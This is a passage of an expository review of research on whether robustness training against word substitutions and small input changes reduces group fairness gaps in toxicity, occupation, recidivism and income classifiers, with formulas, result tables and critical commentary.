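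If instability causes part of the difference between groups, training a classifier to be more stable should reduce that difference. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* on two tasks other than sentiment classification: detecting toxic comments and identifying people's occupations from their biographies.

They used "certified" methods, which aim to guarantee that no combination of listed word substitutions will change the label. One method, interval bound propagation, treats a word and its substitutes as a region in the space of word embeddings. It calculates an upper limit on the loss for any point in that region, and training minimises

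$$(1 - \lambda)\,\ell(x) + \lambda\,\ell_{\max}(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the ordinary loss, $\ell_{\max}(x)$ is the upper limit and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They applied this to a small convolutional network (CNN). For BERT they used SAFER, which makes random synonym substitutions during training.

Their fairness measure adds up how far each group's rate is from the overall rate:

$$\sum_{z} |f_z - f_{\text{overall}}|$$

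For occupations, $f$ is the true positive rate, so zero means equality of opportunity (people in an occupation are recognised equally often whatever their gender). For toxicity, they add the same sum for false positives, and zero means equality of odds. The results were:

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Stability training | Stability training with gender swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, CNN | 0.508 | 0.184 | 0.237 |
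| Toxicity, BERT | 0.553 | 0.286 | 0.347 |
| Occupation, CNN | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.104 |
| Occupation, BERT | 0.148 | 0.134 | 0.097 |

Stability training cut the toxicity gap by about half or more, but barely changed the occupation gap unless the word lists also included gender swaps such as "he" for "she". Adding those swaps made the toxicity results worse. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the toxicity test also covers sexual orientation and non-binary gender, which the swaps leave out. The methods also lowered performance on occupations by four to five points for both models.

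The large gains in toxicity classification may not all be gains in fairness. The CNN's gap in false positives fell from 0.197 to 0.005, which could mean that it treats groups equally or that it rarely labels anything toxic. The paper warns that a classifier that labels nothing toxic has no gap in true positives, but it reports the gaps without the underlying rates, so readers can't rule out the second explanation.

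Another result suggests that stability alone doesn't ensure fairness. When Pruksachatkun and colleagues combined interval bound propagation with either of two established bias-reduction methods, the toxicity CNN still classified 89% or 90% of comments correctly under every listed substitution, compared with 93% for interval bound propagation alone. But the fairness gap rose again to 0.459 or 0.473, close to the original 0.508.

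They also looked at which words the classifiers relied on. Across 488 comments, gender terms appeared among each comment's five most important words 37 times for the ordinary CNN and 23 times for the stable one. This fits the idea that stability training reduces reliance on identity terms, but a drop was most likely in the comments they chose, which the ordinary model had wrongly called toxic and the stable one had got right.

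Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on sentiment. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) develops guarantees that cover both synonyms and gender bias, but it doesn't repeat the comparison. Cresswell's review, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), gives reasons why the result may not hold everywhere. Training against attacks can widen differences in accuracy between classes, and fairness methods can move examples closer to the decision boundary, which makes their predicted labels easier to flip.

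### Changing the prediction instead of the classifier

A company that can't retrain its classifier can still combine its outputs for several versions of a text. *CAFP* (2026) averages the predictions for both values of a protected attribute $a$:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(f(x, a) + f(x, 1 - a)\right)$$

For a review, this would mean averaging the scores of the Christian and Muslim versions. Both versions are then guaranteed the same score, much as Garg and colleagues' "blindness" made the listed identity terms interchangeable. This makes sense only if swapping the religion shouldn't affect the score.

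In *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries*, Gregio, Pons and colleagues (2025) present a method that reverses a model's answer if too few altered versions of the input produce the same answer. They tested it on Llama 3 8B's predictions of whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. Each record had eight versions, which varied race, sex and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour.

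Averaged over eight prompts, the difference in true positive rate between Black and white defendants fell from 0.235 to 0.091, while the difference in precision rose from 0.096 to 0.174. Overall accuracy stayed at about 0.66.

The rule requires 90% agreement, but seven out of eight is only 87.5%, so a single version with a different answer is enough to reverse the answer the other seven share. If the eight versions are all the combinations of the three features, the method reverses the answer for every version of an inconsistent record. Two versions that had different answers before will still have different answers afterwards, so the flip rate for group swaps doesn't change. The severity of the charge is also arguably relevant to the prediction, so an answer that changes with it isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

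### What stability leaves in place

Averaging over paraphrases would help the Muslim plumbers in the invented example. If rewording moves the score independently each time, averaging four paraphrases halves the score's standard deviation. The flip rate falls from 12% to about 1% for Muslim plumbers and from 4% to almost zero for Christian plumbers. This removes most of the gap without any adjustment for religion.

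Such gains suggest a shared cause because a classifier that gives too much weight to single words will react strongly to both synonyms and identity terms, and reducing that weight should reduce both reactions. But in the version of the example where "Muslim" moves scores towards the threshold, praise for Muslim plumbers still has a mean score of 0.635 after the averaging, compared with 0.70 for Christian plumbers. The group effect is as large as before, even though the flip rates have nearly converged.

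Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, found a similar split in real data, though with census-style records instead of text. Their classifiers predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year, and they measured the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. They then attacked the classifiers with small changes to numerical fields such as age and working hours:

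| Classifier and training | Gap without attack | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 18.95 points | 23.85 points |
| Logistic regression, stability | 18.48 points | 19.18 points |
| Small neural network, ordinary | 18.64 points | 24.22 points |
| Small neural network, stability | 18.30 points | 18.89 points |

Stability training removed 86% to 90% of the gap's growth under attack but almost none of the original gap. The remaining 18 points are clearly not due to instability, and they aren't all bias either, because more of the men in the data had high incomes.

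To reduce that gap, Rivas and Frank had to add an explicit limit on the difference between men's and women's average predictions. A moderate limit cut the gap under attack to between 9 and 10 points, but it reversed the gap in how often the models correctly identified people with high incomes. Without the limit, the stable logistic regression identified high-income men 16 points more often than high-income women. With it, the model identified the women about 3 points more often. The neural network's 10-point advantage for men became an equal advantage for women.
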